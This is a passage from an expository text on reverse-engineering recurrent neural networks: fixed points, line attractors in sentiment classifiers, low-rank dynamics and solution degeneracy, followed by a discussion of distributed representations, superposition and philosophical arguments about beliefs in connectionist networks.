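The usual justification for linearising is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which covers *hyperbolic* fixed points. For a rule in discrete steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linearised rule has an absolute value of exactly 1. The discrete version of the theorem also requires the rule to be reversible near the point. Close to such a point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the nonlinear trajectories into the linear ones. The linear rule therefore correctly predicts whether nearby states approach or leave, and along how many directions. The theorem doesn't specify how large this neighbourhood is, and the change of coordinates need not preserve speeds or distances.

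The guarantee fails at non-hyperbolic points. For example, the rules h → h − h³ and h → h + h³, where h is a single number, both have a fixed point at 0. Linearising either rule there drops the cubed term and gives h → h, which leaves every value unchanged. But the cubed term determines whether h shrinks or grows. Starting from 0.1, the first rule gives 0.099 and h keeps shrinking, while the second gives 0.101 and h keeps growing.

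Every point on a line attractor is non-hyperbolic. Two neighbouring points on the line both stay where they are, so the displacement between them does not change, and the eigenvalue in that direction must be 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the case that these studies report most often. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the problem and say that it has not seemed to matter much in practice. In trained networks the eigenvalue is usually close to 1 but not exactly 1, so the theorem may apply, but perhaps only in a tiny neighbourhood of the fixed point. The case for a line attractor has to rest on other evidence, such as finding many fixed points along the line and comparing the linear predictions with the network's actual steps.

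### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is mostly zero but occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore pulses on the other two. The network must therefore be able to hold 2³ = 8 combinations of signs.

The search started from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just to either side of a saddle went to different attractors. The remaining two points each had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

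This suggests that a pulse changes the memory by carrying the state past a saddle, after which the state falls into the next attractor on its own. To check, Sussillo and Barak took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulses grew, the trajectories came closer to the saddle before turning back, until at some size the state crossed over and settled at the new memory. Nobody had designed the network to work this way, and it had more saddles than it needed, with more than one between some pairs of memories.

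A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to store two continuous numbers. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of almost all slow points, with only two exact fixed points. States on the sheet drifted noticeably only over times on the order of 1,000 seconds, much longer than a trial, which lasted about 30 seconds.

### Counting words along a line

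These tasks were deliberately simple. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to a practical task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on each of three collections of film and business reviews. Each network receives a review one word at a time, and after the last word a weighted sum of the units' activity (the readout) determines the classification.

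Individual units seemed impossible to interpret, but in a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state as a whole. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network. They lay along a one-dimensional curve that pointed in the direction the readout measures.

The linear rule shows how a word moves the state along this line. Each eigenvalue comes with two vectors. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of an input goes into that mode of activity, and the right eigenvector r gives the direction in which the state then moves. After k further words, the contribution of a word x to the mode is

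λᵏ (ℓᵀ K x) r

For the slowest mode, λ was close to 1, which gave a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest faded faster. Since the average review had about 175 words, only a few modes could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end. The number ℓᵀKx was large for words like "amazing", large with the opposite sign for words like "horrible", and near zero for neutral words. The vector r pointed along the line of fixed points. So the network adds up positive and negative words, much as the two-unit network adds up its inputs.

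Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement in every combination of network and data, although one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. The line attractor explains the main operation, but it cannot replace the network. The linear rule's prediction of the next state was typically off by about 10%. These errors built up over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original.

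### How "not" changes the words after it

A network that only counted words would get "not bad" wrong. In a linear system, the effect of "not bad" is the sum of the effects of "not" and "bad", so neither word can change the other's effect. The better networks do use word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points, close to the level of a model that ignores order.

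"Not" pushes the state off the line, where the input matrix K is different, so the next word has a different effect. This effect wears off as the state relaxes back to the line over the next five to ten words. Measuring how much K changed after each of the 10,000 most common words produced a list of words that work this way. It included "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars".

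One plane accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the sideways pushes. In that plane, the state decayed with an average time constant of 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 words along the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the state's component in this plane at every step. The network stopped responding to context but still added up positive and negative words, which is good evidence that the two operations use separate directions.

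The network's initial state also lay off the line, displaced within the plane in a way that amplified the first words of a review. Removing this offset lowered accuracy on new reviews by 0.17 percentage points, while removing a random plane instead did not lower it.

Perhaps the best test of the account was to build it into a much simpler model. A word-counting model scored 93.57% on Yelp reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo modified it so that certain words temporarily changed the weight of the words after them, and the beginning and end of a review received extra weight. The modified model scored 95.63%, against 95.84% for the best recurrent network, so about nine tenths of the network's advantage came from effects that the analysis had identified. These effects were easy to miss because the sideways movements are small compared with movement along the line and do not show up in the two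 directions of greatest variation.

### From weights to a few variables

So far the low-dimensional structure has come from watching the state. In some networks it follows directly from the weights. Take the rule h(t+1) = Wφ(h(t)), where φ is the nonlinear function applied to each unit, and suppose that W has *rank* 1, meaning that it is the product of a column m and a row nᵀ. Then Wφ(h) is always a multiple of m. After the first step the state must be h = mκ, where κ is a single number, and the update rule reduces to

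κ(t+1) = nᵀφ(mκ(t))

This is a closed update rule for κ, however many units the network has. The vector m gives the pattern of activity that κ represents, and n determines how the current pattern sets the next value of κ. A rank-3 matrix gives three such numbers. Inputs also let activity vary along the directions in which they arrive.

The two-unit matrix has rank 2, since it is the sum of a part that keeps the sum and a part that halves the difference:

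W = ½ [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + ¼ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Dropping the second part leaves a rank-1 network that stores the sum just as well and loses the difference in a single step.

Sussillo and Barak trained only the three output vectors of the three-bit network, but the outputs also fed back into the network, so training changed the effective weights among the 1,000 units by a matrix of rank 3. The full weight matrix was not low-rank because it still included the random weights from before training. According to *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), training often produces recurrent weights of approximately low rank, and the rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of task dimensions.

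### Switching between linear rules automatically

With the standard method, the user still has to choose which fixed point to linearise around at each moment, and errors accumulate over long runs. Smith and colleagues automated the choice by training a second network alongside the recurrent one. The second network takes the current state and returns a nearby fixed or slow point. The system linearises the update rule around that point, takes one linear step, and repeats from the new state. The training loss includes penalties for returning points that are not fixed and for letting the linear trajectory stray from the nonlinear one.

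On a version of the three-bit task, this system ran through entire trials with much less error than the standard method had when predicting one step at a time. On another task, the network received two noisy signals, labelled motion and colour, and had to add up whichever one a context signal selected. In either context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decayed quickly. That mode's left eigenvector lined up with the relevant signal and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant signal entered the network but did not accumulate.

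Joint training can change the network it is meant to explain. When Smith and colleagues applied it to an ordinary network they had already trained on the three-bit task, the network's fixed points ended up in a different arrangement. On the motion and colour task, the arrangement hardly changed. The method is therefore useful for building networks that people can analyse, but less reliable for describing an existing network.

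### Recurrent layers in current language models

Many recurrent layers in today's language models are easier to analyse in one respect, because their update is already linear in the state. The Gated DeltaNet rule from the first section can be rearranged as

S(t) = α(t) S(t−1)(I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ) + β(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. If k has length 1, one token multiplies whatever the memory holds for the key k by α(1 − β), and whatever it holds for perpendicular keys by α. These factors are exact eigenvalues. A layer that keeps α at 0.99 has a time constant of about 100 tokens, and it would need 0.9999 to reach 10,000. State-space models such as Mamba, a related family of recurrent layers, also update their state linearly, with factors that the model computes from the current token.

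Fixed points are less useful here because the matrix that multiplies the memory changes with every token. No single set of eigenvalues describes a long passage, so researchers have to multiply the matrices for the actual text to learn what remains in memory. If α stays below 1 and nothing new arrives, the only fixed point is an empty memory. In the sentiment networks, "not" altered the effect of "bad" by moving the state to a place where the rule was different. Here, "not" can alter that effect only through α, β, k and v, which the model computes from the output of earlier layers.

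### Same task, different dynamics

The main objection to these accounts is that each describes only the networks that someone trained. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that were trained with identical settings and performed similarly but worked differently. In one task, a network had to measure the time between two signals and then reproduce it. The second signal sent the state to a new area of state space in one network but not in another. In a task that required remembering a stimulus, some trajectories cycled during the delay instead of settling at a point.

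*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures. The group of units behind the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most training runs. The beta and gamma rhythms varied more. Each covers a broad band of frequencies, so a network can satisfy the task with a peak anywhere in the band.

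Qian and Pehlevan show that even a very simple task can have two very different solutions. A linear network receives a single pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ. If the weights must be kept small, and τ is at least 1 in units of the network's own decay time, the best solution is a rank-1 line attractor that holds the value throughout the delay. A chain works far better for keeping activity low. The signal grows as it passes through many perpendicular directions and reaches the output after the delay. With N units, the total activity can be as low as roughly πτ/N, so lengthening the chain can make it arbitrarily small. The chain is an example of the temporary growth described earlier, which one would not predict from its eigenvalues alone, since they imply only decay.

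Gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the line attractor, as Qian and Pehlevan also prove under certain assumptions. This makes the sentiment results harder to interpret, because many trained networks may share a line attractor as much because of the training procedure's bias toward small weights as because of the demands of the task. A brain that has to save energy might solve the task differently. In the low-activity networks, the directions with the most activity were not the ones with the most influence on the output, so keeping only the largest components would discard the important ones. These networks were also the most sensitive to noise, which limits how far a real system could reduce its activity.

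Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much solutions varied (*degeneracy*) across 3,400 networks on four tasks. To compare the dynamics of two networks, they fitted a linear rule to the activity of each and measured how much the rules differed after the rotation that best aligned them. They compared weights after reordering the units so that they best matched, and behaviour by the spread of errors when they doubled the length of the trial or its delay. In their results, "feature learning" means how much training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with.

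| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network, with feature learning held constant | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty on high-rank or dense weights | Less | Less | Less |

Harder tasks thus lead networks to have more similar dynamics but less similar weights, which is a reason to compare networks by how their states move. However, similarity on the training task may not extend to longer trials. In the row for feature learning, networks with more similar dynamics on the training task behaved less alike on those trials.

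For some tasks, theory explains why different systems should find similar solutions. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a system that receives noisy evidence about a point in a D-dimensional space and must say on which side of several boundaries the point lies. They prove that if at least D boundaries face in enough different directions, any system that gives the correct probabilities must contain an estimate of the point. Each probability reveals the distance to one boundary, and enough distances determine a location. The theorem does not determine which dynamics maintain the estimate, but in the recurrent networks they trained with D = 2, it sat on a two-dimensional continuous attractor.

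### Reusable motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that different tasks can share dynamics within a single network. They trained networks on 15 tasks from research on cognition. In one, the network receives a direction on a circle and, after a delay, must respond in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it must respond in the opposite direction. An additional input indicates the current task.

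Because the inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial, each phase has its own set of fixed points. To compare two tasks, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task input from one to the other in 20 small steps and tracked the fixed points. They counted a point as shared if it moved smoothly without changing its stability. In both direction tasks, the network stored the planned response on the same ring of fixed points. At response time, the ring rotated so that the planned response affected the output. Driscoll and colleagues call recurring structures like this ring *dynamical motifs*.

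Motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that together used the "anti" motif and the memory ring. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new input for the "anti" memory task. The networks learned this task about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that hadn't previously been trained on an "anti" task learned it slowly and unreliably.

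Shared motifs appeared in every design tested, including large networks without noise, where an economical solution was unnecessary. But the arrangement of the fixed points still differed from case to case. This fits with the studies of degeneracy. Networks may all store the direction on a ring but differ in where the ring lies and how the state reaches it. A claim about how networks in general solve a task therefore needs evidence from many training runs, but an explanation of one network does not, because it remains true of that network even if another works differently.

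Driscoll and colleagues' method can show that two tasks share a motif but can't rule it out, because a fixed point that vanishes along one route between the tasks might survive along another. They also avoided tasks with continuously changing inputs, for which fixed points may be a poor guide.

Silencing groups of units that are active in the same phases can reveal which units carry a motif. Silencing one such group stopped the ring from turning towards the output and harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. This method worked in networks whose units could take only positive values. In networks whose units could also take negative values, similar groupings of tasks appeared, but they did not correspond to separate sets of units.

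## Why distributed activity does not divide into unit-level states

In most trained networks, the units do not each stand for one thing, so an explanation cannot simply list what each unit stands for and use the update rule to show how those things affect one another. The networks that classified reviews, for example, added up positive and negative words along a direction that spanned many units, and the units looked meaningless when examined one at a time.

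### Local and distributed representations

The usual definition comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which contrasts two ways for a network to represent a set of things. In a *local representation*, each thing has its own unit. In a *distributed representation*, each thing has a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton and his colleagues thought that a brain or a large network would still need separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, but that two mental images would be two patterns in the same module.

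Overlapping patterns allow a network to generalise. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a network has one unit that is active for every ape and one for each species, and estimates how much an animal likes onions by adding the weights from the active units. All the weights start at zero. To learn the value 1 for chimpanzees, the network divides the error equally between the two active units, so "ape" and "chimpanzee" each get a weight of 0.5. This raises the estimate for gorillas from 0 to 0.5 without any training on gorillas. If the network then learns the value 0 for gibbons, it subtracts 0.25 from the weights for both "ape" and "gibbon", and the estimate for gorillas falls to 0.25.

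The estimate for chimpanzees also drops, from 1 to 0.75, although the network has learned nothing new about chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues call this harmful effect of overlap *interference*. Perpendicular patterns would prevent interference but also generalisation.

People use the word "distributed" in several ways, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder noted in 1991, according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*. Three claims in particular are easy to confuse:

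- One unit serves many contents.
- One content needs many units.
- A content has no closed update rule of its own, so nobody can predict its next value from its present value and the input alone.

The 1986 definition combines the first two claims, but either can hold without the other. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, it represents two contents, even if each content uses only that unit. If a network has ten identical units for "dog", one content uses many units, but each unit represents only one content. The claim about update rules instead concerns change, and it matters most for explanation because we can follow a content with a closed rule through a computation while ignoring everything else.

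### Testing whether a rule is closed

Let φ be a map from activation states to some quantity, such as the sum of all the activations. With F as the network's update rule, φ has a *closed update rule* if there is a function G such that

φ(F(h, x)) = G(φ(h), x)

for every state h and every input x. On the left, the network takes a step and someone then measures the quantity. On the right, someone measures the quantity first and works out its next value from that measurement and the input. If the two always agree, nothing else about the state makes a difference to φ.

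To test whether G exists, we can give the same input to two states with the same value of φ. If φ then differs between them, no G can exist, because G would have to return two values for the same arguments.

In a linear network, h(t+1) = W h(t) + x(t), a weighted sum of the activations, φ(h) = pᵀh, has its own update rule if its next value depends on h only through φ. That next value is pᵀWh + pᵀx, so the condition holds exactly when pᵀW is a multiple of pᵀ, which makes p a left eigenvector of W. In the two-unit network, where W = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]], the sum s = h₁ + h₂ has its own rule, because p = (1, 1) and (1, 1)W = (1, 1). Unit 1 alone does not, because p = (1, 0) and (1, 0)W = (0.75, 0.25), which is not a multiple of p. A content can therefore be distributed across units and still have its own update rule.

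A quantity helps an explanation if it leaves out most of the state, still has a closed rule, and matters for the network's output. A closed rule alone is not enough, because the complete state has one, namely F itself, and so does any quantity that never changes.

### The same network with a rectifier

Now add a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, as many real networks do:

h(t+1) = max(0, W h(t) + x(t))

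Start from the states (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which both have the sum 1, and give each the input (0, −0.5).

| Starting state | Before the rectifier | After the rectifier | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Both cases started with the same sum and input, but the new sums differ, so the current sum and input no longer determine the next sum. In the linear network, both new sums would have been 0.5. The extra 0.25 appears because the rectifier raised unit 2 from −0.25 to 0.

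How much the rectifier adds depends on the difference d = h₁ − h₂. Before rectification, unit 2 has the value s/2 − d/4 + x₂, so a larger d pushes it further below zero. Predicting the sum s therefore requires knowing d as well. Together, s and d have a closed rule, but they are just the full state in different coordinates, so the description is no simpler than one using h₁ and h₂.

Whether the rule fails depends on the inputs and their timing. If the activations start non-negative and no input is ever negative, the rectifier never changes anything, and the sum follows its rule exactly. Suppose instead that the network starts at (1, 0) but receives the input only after three steps, when the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.125. The new sum is then about 0.53 instead of 0.75, much closer to the 0.5 that the old rule predicts. Someone who studied this network only with slow or positive inputs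 could conclude that it adds up its inputs, which is true for the inputs they tested.

### Units and patterns as two levels

The rectifier affects units and patterns differently because it acts on each unit separately. Smolensky's "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), compares descriptions by units and by patterns in linear and nonlinear networks. *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) summarises one of the chapter's results. If a network represents several things at once by adding their patterns together, a second network with one unit per pattern describes the first at a higher level. Rotating the coordinate axes until they point along the meaningful patterns converts the first network into the second.

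In symbols, let the columns of a matrix P be the patterns, and let c list how strongly each is present, so that h = Pc. If there are as many independent patterns as units, P has an inverse, and the linear rule becomes

c(t+1) = P⁻¹WP c(t) + P⁻¹x(t)

This rule also describes a linear network. With the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two-unit network's new weight matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]], so each new unit is connected only to itself. A device built this way would behave exactly like the original if its inputs and outputs were translated to match. The behaviour of a linear network therefore cannot show whether its units or its patterns are the real parts.

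If the network applies a nonlinear function σ to each unit, the rule for the patterns becomes

c(t+1) = P⁻¹ σ(WP c(t) + x(t))

Now P⁻¹ can't be moved inside σ. The unit rule is still a weighted sum followed by σ, but the pattern rule usually doesn't have this simple form. To find the next strength of one pattern, one generally has to convert all the patterns back into unit activations, apply σ and convert the result back into pattern strengths. In 1988 Smolensky made this asymmetry central to his account of the mind. He proposed that exact and complete principles exist only for units, and that descriptions in terms of meaningful patterns will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

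An imprecise description can still be very good. Legendre and her co-authors worked with a quantity called harmony instead of the update rule. Harmony is H = aᵀWa, where a lists the activations of all the units. In many kinds of network, each update increases H. If a is a sum of patterns, multiplying out the formula gives only one term for each pattern and one for each pair of patterns. One can therefore calculate H exactly from the patterns, without knowing any unit's activation.

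Legendre and colleagues used this to model which sentences French speakers find acceptable with certain intransitive verbs. They treated the harmony terms as unknown constants and fitted them to the data, without fully specifying the underlying network. The fitted model correctly predicted the acceptability of all but two of 760 sentence types. This coverage is impressive, but it depends on an idealisation they state openly, that the network always reaches the state with the greatest harmony. The method cannot reveal the steps by which a network reaches that state.

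### Grammatical number in Elman's network

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word, and the network developed activity patterns that nobody had chosen. Each of the 23 vocabulary items, including the full stop, had its own input unit, so the input did not indicate that "boy" and "boys" are related, or that either is a noun. The network was trained on four successive sets of 10,000 sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose from none to three quarters. In earlier attempts, a network that received the full range of sentences from the start had failed to learn the task.

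The trained network predicted well on new sentences. After "boys who Mary chases", for instance, it predicted a plural verb, to agree with "boys", and did not predict an object for "chases", because "boys" already fills that role. To find out how, Elman recorded the activations of the 70 hidden units after every word. He took "distributed" to mean that grammatical distinctions would not line up with single units, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in state space along which the activity varies most.

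The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared two sentences:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The two trajectories separated along this component at the first noun, stayed apart throughout "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters. In the plane of components 1 and 3, subject and object nouns lay in different areas, and a verb's position depended on whether it requires, allows or excludes an object. In the plane of components 1 and 11, a relative clause repeated the main clause's path, but shifted to one side. A clause inside that clause was shifted further, and the positions became unreliable after about three levels of embedding.

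Does the number of the subject have a closed update rule here? The second sentence suggests that it does not. The word "chase" occurs twice, and the main subject is plural both times. After the first "chase" the network still holds on to the number, and after the second it lets it go. The present value and the input are the same, but the outcome differs, so something else in the state must determine whether a verb belongs to the relative clause or to the main one. The number and the position in the sentence might have a closed rule together. (This treats number as a variable that can be singular, plural or no longer stored, and ignores small differences in the component's exact value.)

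Elman's evidence is observational. The second principal component clearly carries information about number, but to confirm that the network uses it to choose verbs, someone would have to change the component directly and see whether the predicted verb changes. Elman also warned that principal components can give an incomplete picture because they are linear, while later steps may combine them nonlinearly.

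### More features than dimensions

So far there have been at most as many patterns as units. Legendre and her co-authors used "superposition" to mean adding patterns together. In current work on neural networks, the term usually means that a network represents more features than its state space has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

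The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Place the features in the plane at 120° to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The state is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. A feature at full strength gives a reading of 1 in its own direction and −0.5 in each of the others. A rectifier then removes the negative readings.

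| Active features | State | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readings are perfect, so the network can represent three features in the space needed for two. When two are active and equally strong, each appears at half its true strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears from the readings. When all three are fully active, they cancel, leaving the network in the same state as when none is active.

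Much of this interference comes from the simple way of reading. If at least one of the three features is absent, subtracting the lowest reading from each reading (before the rectifier) and multiplying by 2/3 recovers the true strengths exactly. For features 1 and 2 together, this gives 2/3 × (0.5 + 1) = 1 for each, and 0 for feature 3. But a network would need extra computation to do this. When all three features are active, no method can recover the strengths, because different combinations of strengths produce the same state. A feature's strength is then not a function of the state, so it cannot have a closed update rule as defined above.

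Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 5% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Superposition therefore causes little interference between rare features, and many properties of text are rare.

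One unit's value is not always enough to tell which feature is active. Unit 1 is −0.5 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is active, and unit 2 is 0 both when feature 1 is active and when no feature is. The sum and the difference in the two-unit network are also distributed, but they do not interfere because there are only two of them and they are perpendicular. An analyst can separate them by changing the axes. With superposition, no choice of two axes gives each of the three features its own coordinate.

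### Can a distributed network hold separate beliefs?

Some philosophers have drawn a much stronger conclusion, that distributed networks of a certain kind leave no room for beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the way people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. Suppose that Alice wanted to send some e-mail and also wanted to talk to her research assistant, and that she believed she could do either at her office. She went to the office. Common sense allows that only one of these desires actually moved her, and that the other was idle at the time. It also allows that Henry, waking from a nap, has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator and has forgotten nothing else. A state that someone can gain or lose on its own, and that can be active while others are idle, is *functionally discrete*.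 The argument then runs:

1. According to common sense, beliefs are functionally discrete states that have a meaning and help to cause behaviour.
2. In some networks, the information about any one proposition is scattered over the weights, and each weight helps to store many propositions.
3. Such a network has no functionally discrete state for each proposition, and therefore nothing that common sense could count as a belief.
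4. If networks like this turn out to be the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and his co-authors took no position on whether human memory works this way. They illustrated step 2 by training a network of 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge the truth of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition.

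Hinton and his co-authors similarly say that when a stored pattern is inactive, it does not exist anywhere in the network, and the weights only make it possible to recreate it. But they saw distributed representations as one way of implementing traditional models of memory, in which each proposition has its own place, rather than as an alternative to them. The 1990 argument explicitly excludes networks that merely implement a traditional model.

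Ramsey and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. A critic could identify a belief with the pattern of hidden activity that a proposition produces, but they reply that people keep their beliefs while thinking of other things, whereas the pattern vanishes with the next input. The critic could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern, but they reply that all these dispositions come from the same weights, so it makes no sense to say that one was active and another idle. They worry most that the network might store propositions separately in some way that is hard to see. They concede that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic.

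A memory network with two weights shows that step 3 does not follow from step 2. Each question is a pattern over two inputs, and the answer is the weighted sum of those inputs. With weights (2, 1), the question (1, 1) gets the answer 2 + 1 = 3, and the question (1, −1) gets 2 − 1 = 1. Each weight helps to store both answers. If the weights change to (1.5, 1.5), the first question still gets 3, and the second now gets 0. Both weights have changed, but the network has lost only one answer, much as Henry forgot only about his keys.

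We can also meaningfully ask which stored answer is active. The original weights are the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For the question (1, 1), the second part contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it is inactive and the first part produces the whole output, even though both parts are spread over the same two weights. A state can therefore be functionally discrete without being stored in a separate place.

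This works neatly because the two questions are perpendicular. In the 1990 network, however, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share the same values on 12 of the 16 input units, and the hidden layer is nonlinear, so erasing one proposition might well disturb another. Experiments would be needed to find out. In the review networks, removing one plane of activity stopped "not" from affecting the words after it but left the counting of positive and negative words intact. Neither operation is a belief, but the fact that they can be separated in a distributed network is at least a reason to take the critic's possibility seriously.

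Ramsey and his co-authors also argue that all the networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that can be described in terms of units and weights. That may be true, but networks with very different weights can have similar dynamics, as the comparison of 3,400 recurrent networks showed, so the common feature may be how their states change over time. One can also reject step 1, since people might explain Alice's trip by her desires without assuming anything about how her brain stores them.

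### What single units can and cannot explain

Single units may still matter. Neuroscientists once hoped to explain how the brain represents objects by finding cells that respond to a particular thing, such as a face, but later moved towards studying patterns across whole populations of cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in research on artificial vision networks and reviews the evidence on both sides.

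A 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues has been cited as evidence against explaining activity in terms of single units. The researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for the task's variables, and the activity of the population still revealed those variables. This can happen when a variable has a small effect on many neurons. If the effect on each neuron is only a tenth as large as the neuron's random noise, no neuron looks selective. But averaging 900 such neurons with independent noise reduces the noise 30-fold, which makes the effect three times as large as the noise.

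In artificial networks, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on that unit. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the same point. Selectivity describes what makes a unit active, but the unit's importance depends on how later units use its output. For example, a unit that responds only to dogs makes almost no difference if its outgoing weights are close to zero.

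However, Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that some units in artificial networks had a recognisable meaning, and that changing these units by hand changed the network's behaviour. The effect of changing them is stronger evidence than selectivity alone, because it shows that the network uses them. Morcos and colleagues did not show that selective units are never important, so the two sets of results are compatible.

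Nonlinear functions give a reason to expect some units to be meaningful. In a linear network, one can rotate the axes without changing the behaviour, so a meaningful direction would line up with a unit only by chance. With a rectifier, the axes can no longer be rotated freely, because the rectifier acts on each unit separately and can disturb any other direction. This may be why, in the networks trained on 15 tasks, groups of units corresponded to dynamical motifs when activations could only be positive, but not when they could also be negative.

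The effect of switching off a unit can also be a poor guide to the unit's importance. When researchers disable some of the attention heads in a transformer (parts of its attention layers), later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that a head was unimportant. A large effect can mislead too. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions.

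They recommend treating the choice between units and patterns as a hypothesis to test. If a selective unit seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the rest of the population can support the behaviour without it. If a pattern over many units seems to explain the behaviour, they should check whether a few of those units are enough to support it.

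## Parts that continuously influence one another

Distributed activity makes it hard to find the parts of a network. Even after someone has found them, it may be impossible to say what any one part contributes if each depends at every moment on what the others are doing.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In 1962 Herbert Simon described systems that do divide well, which he called *nearly decomposable*. The elements inside each subsystem interact strongly, while the subsystems interact only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period it depends on the others only through an aggregate of their activity, such as a sum or an average.

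For example, a network might have four units in two pairs. At every step, each unit moves a quarter of the way towards its partner and 1% of the way towards the matching unit in the other pair. The difference within a pair roughly halves at each step, but the difference between the pairs' averages shrinks by only 2%, so it takes about 34 steps to halve. We can therefore study one pair for a few steps and ignore the other. For longer runs, we need to know only the other pair's sum. If each unit instead moves 25% of the way towards the matching unit, differences between the pairs shrink as fast as differences within them, and dividing the network into pairs no longer helps.

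### An argument against mechanisms

The philosopher Andy Clark uses the term *continuous reciprocal causation* for cases in which systems constantly affect one another. A standard example, which Tim van Gelder made famous in 1995, is the governor that James Watt used to steady steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, which swing outwards and rise as the engine speeds up. The rising arms close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine therefore depend on each other at every moment.

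Van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how a mind might work without computing. Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, also argued that cognition is the evolution of a state in certain non-computational dynamical systems, and found the best reasons for this view in research on agents that act in a world. Their work supports an argument against mechanistic explanation:

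1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts and shows what each part contributes to the behaviour.
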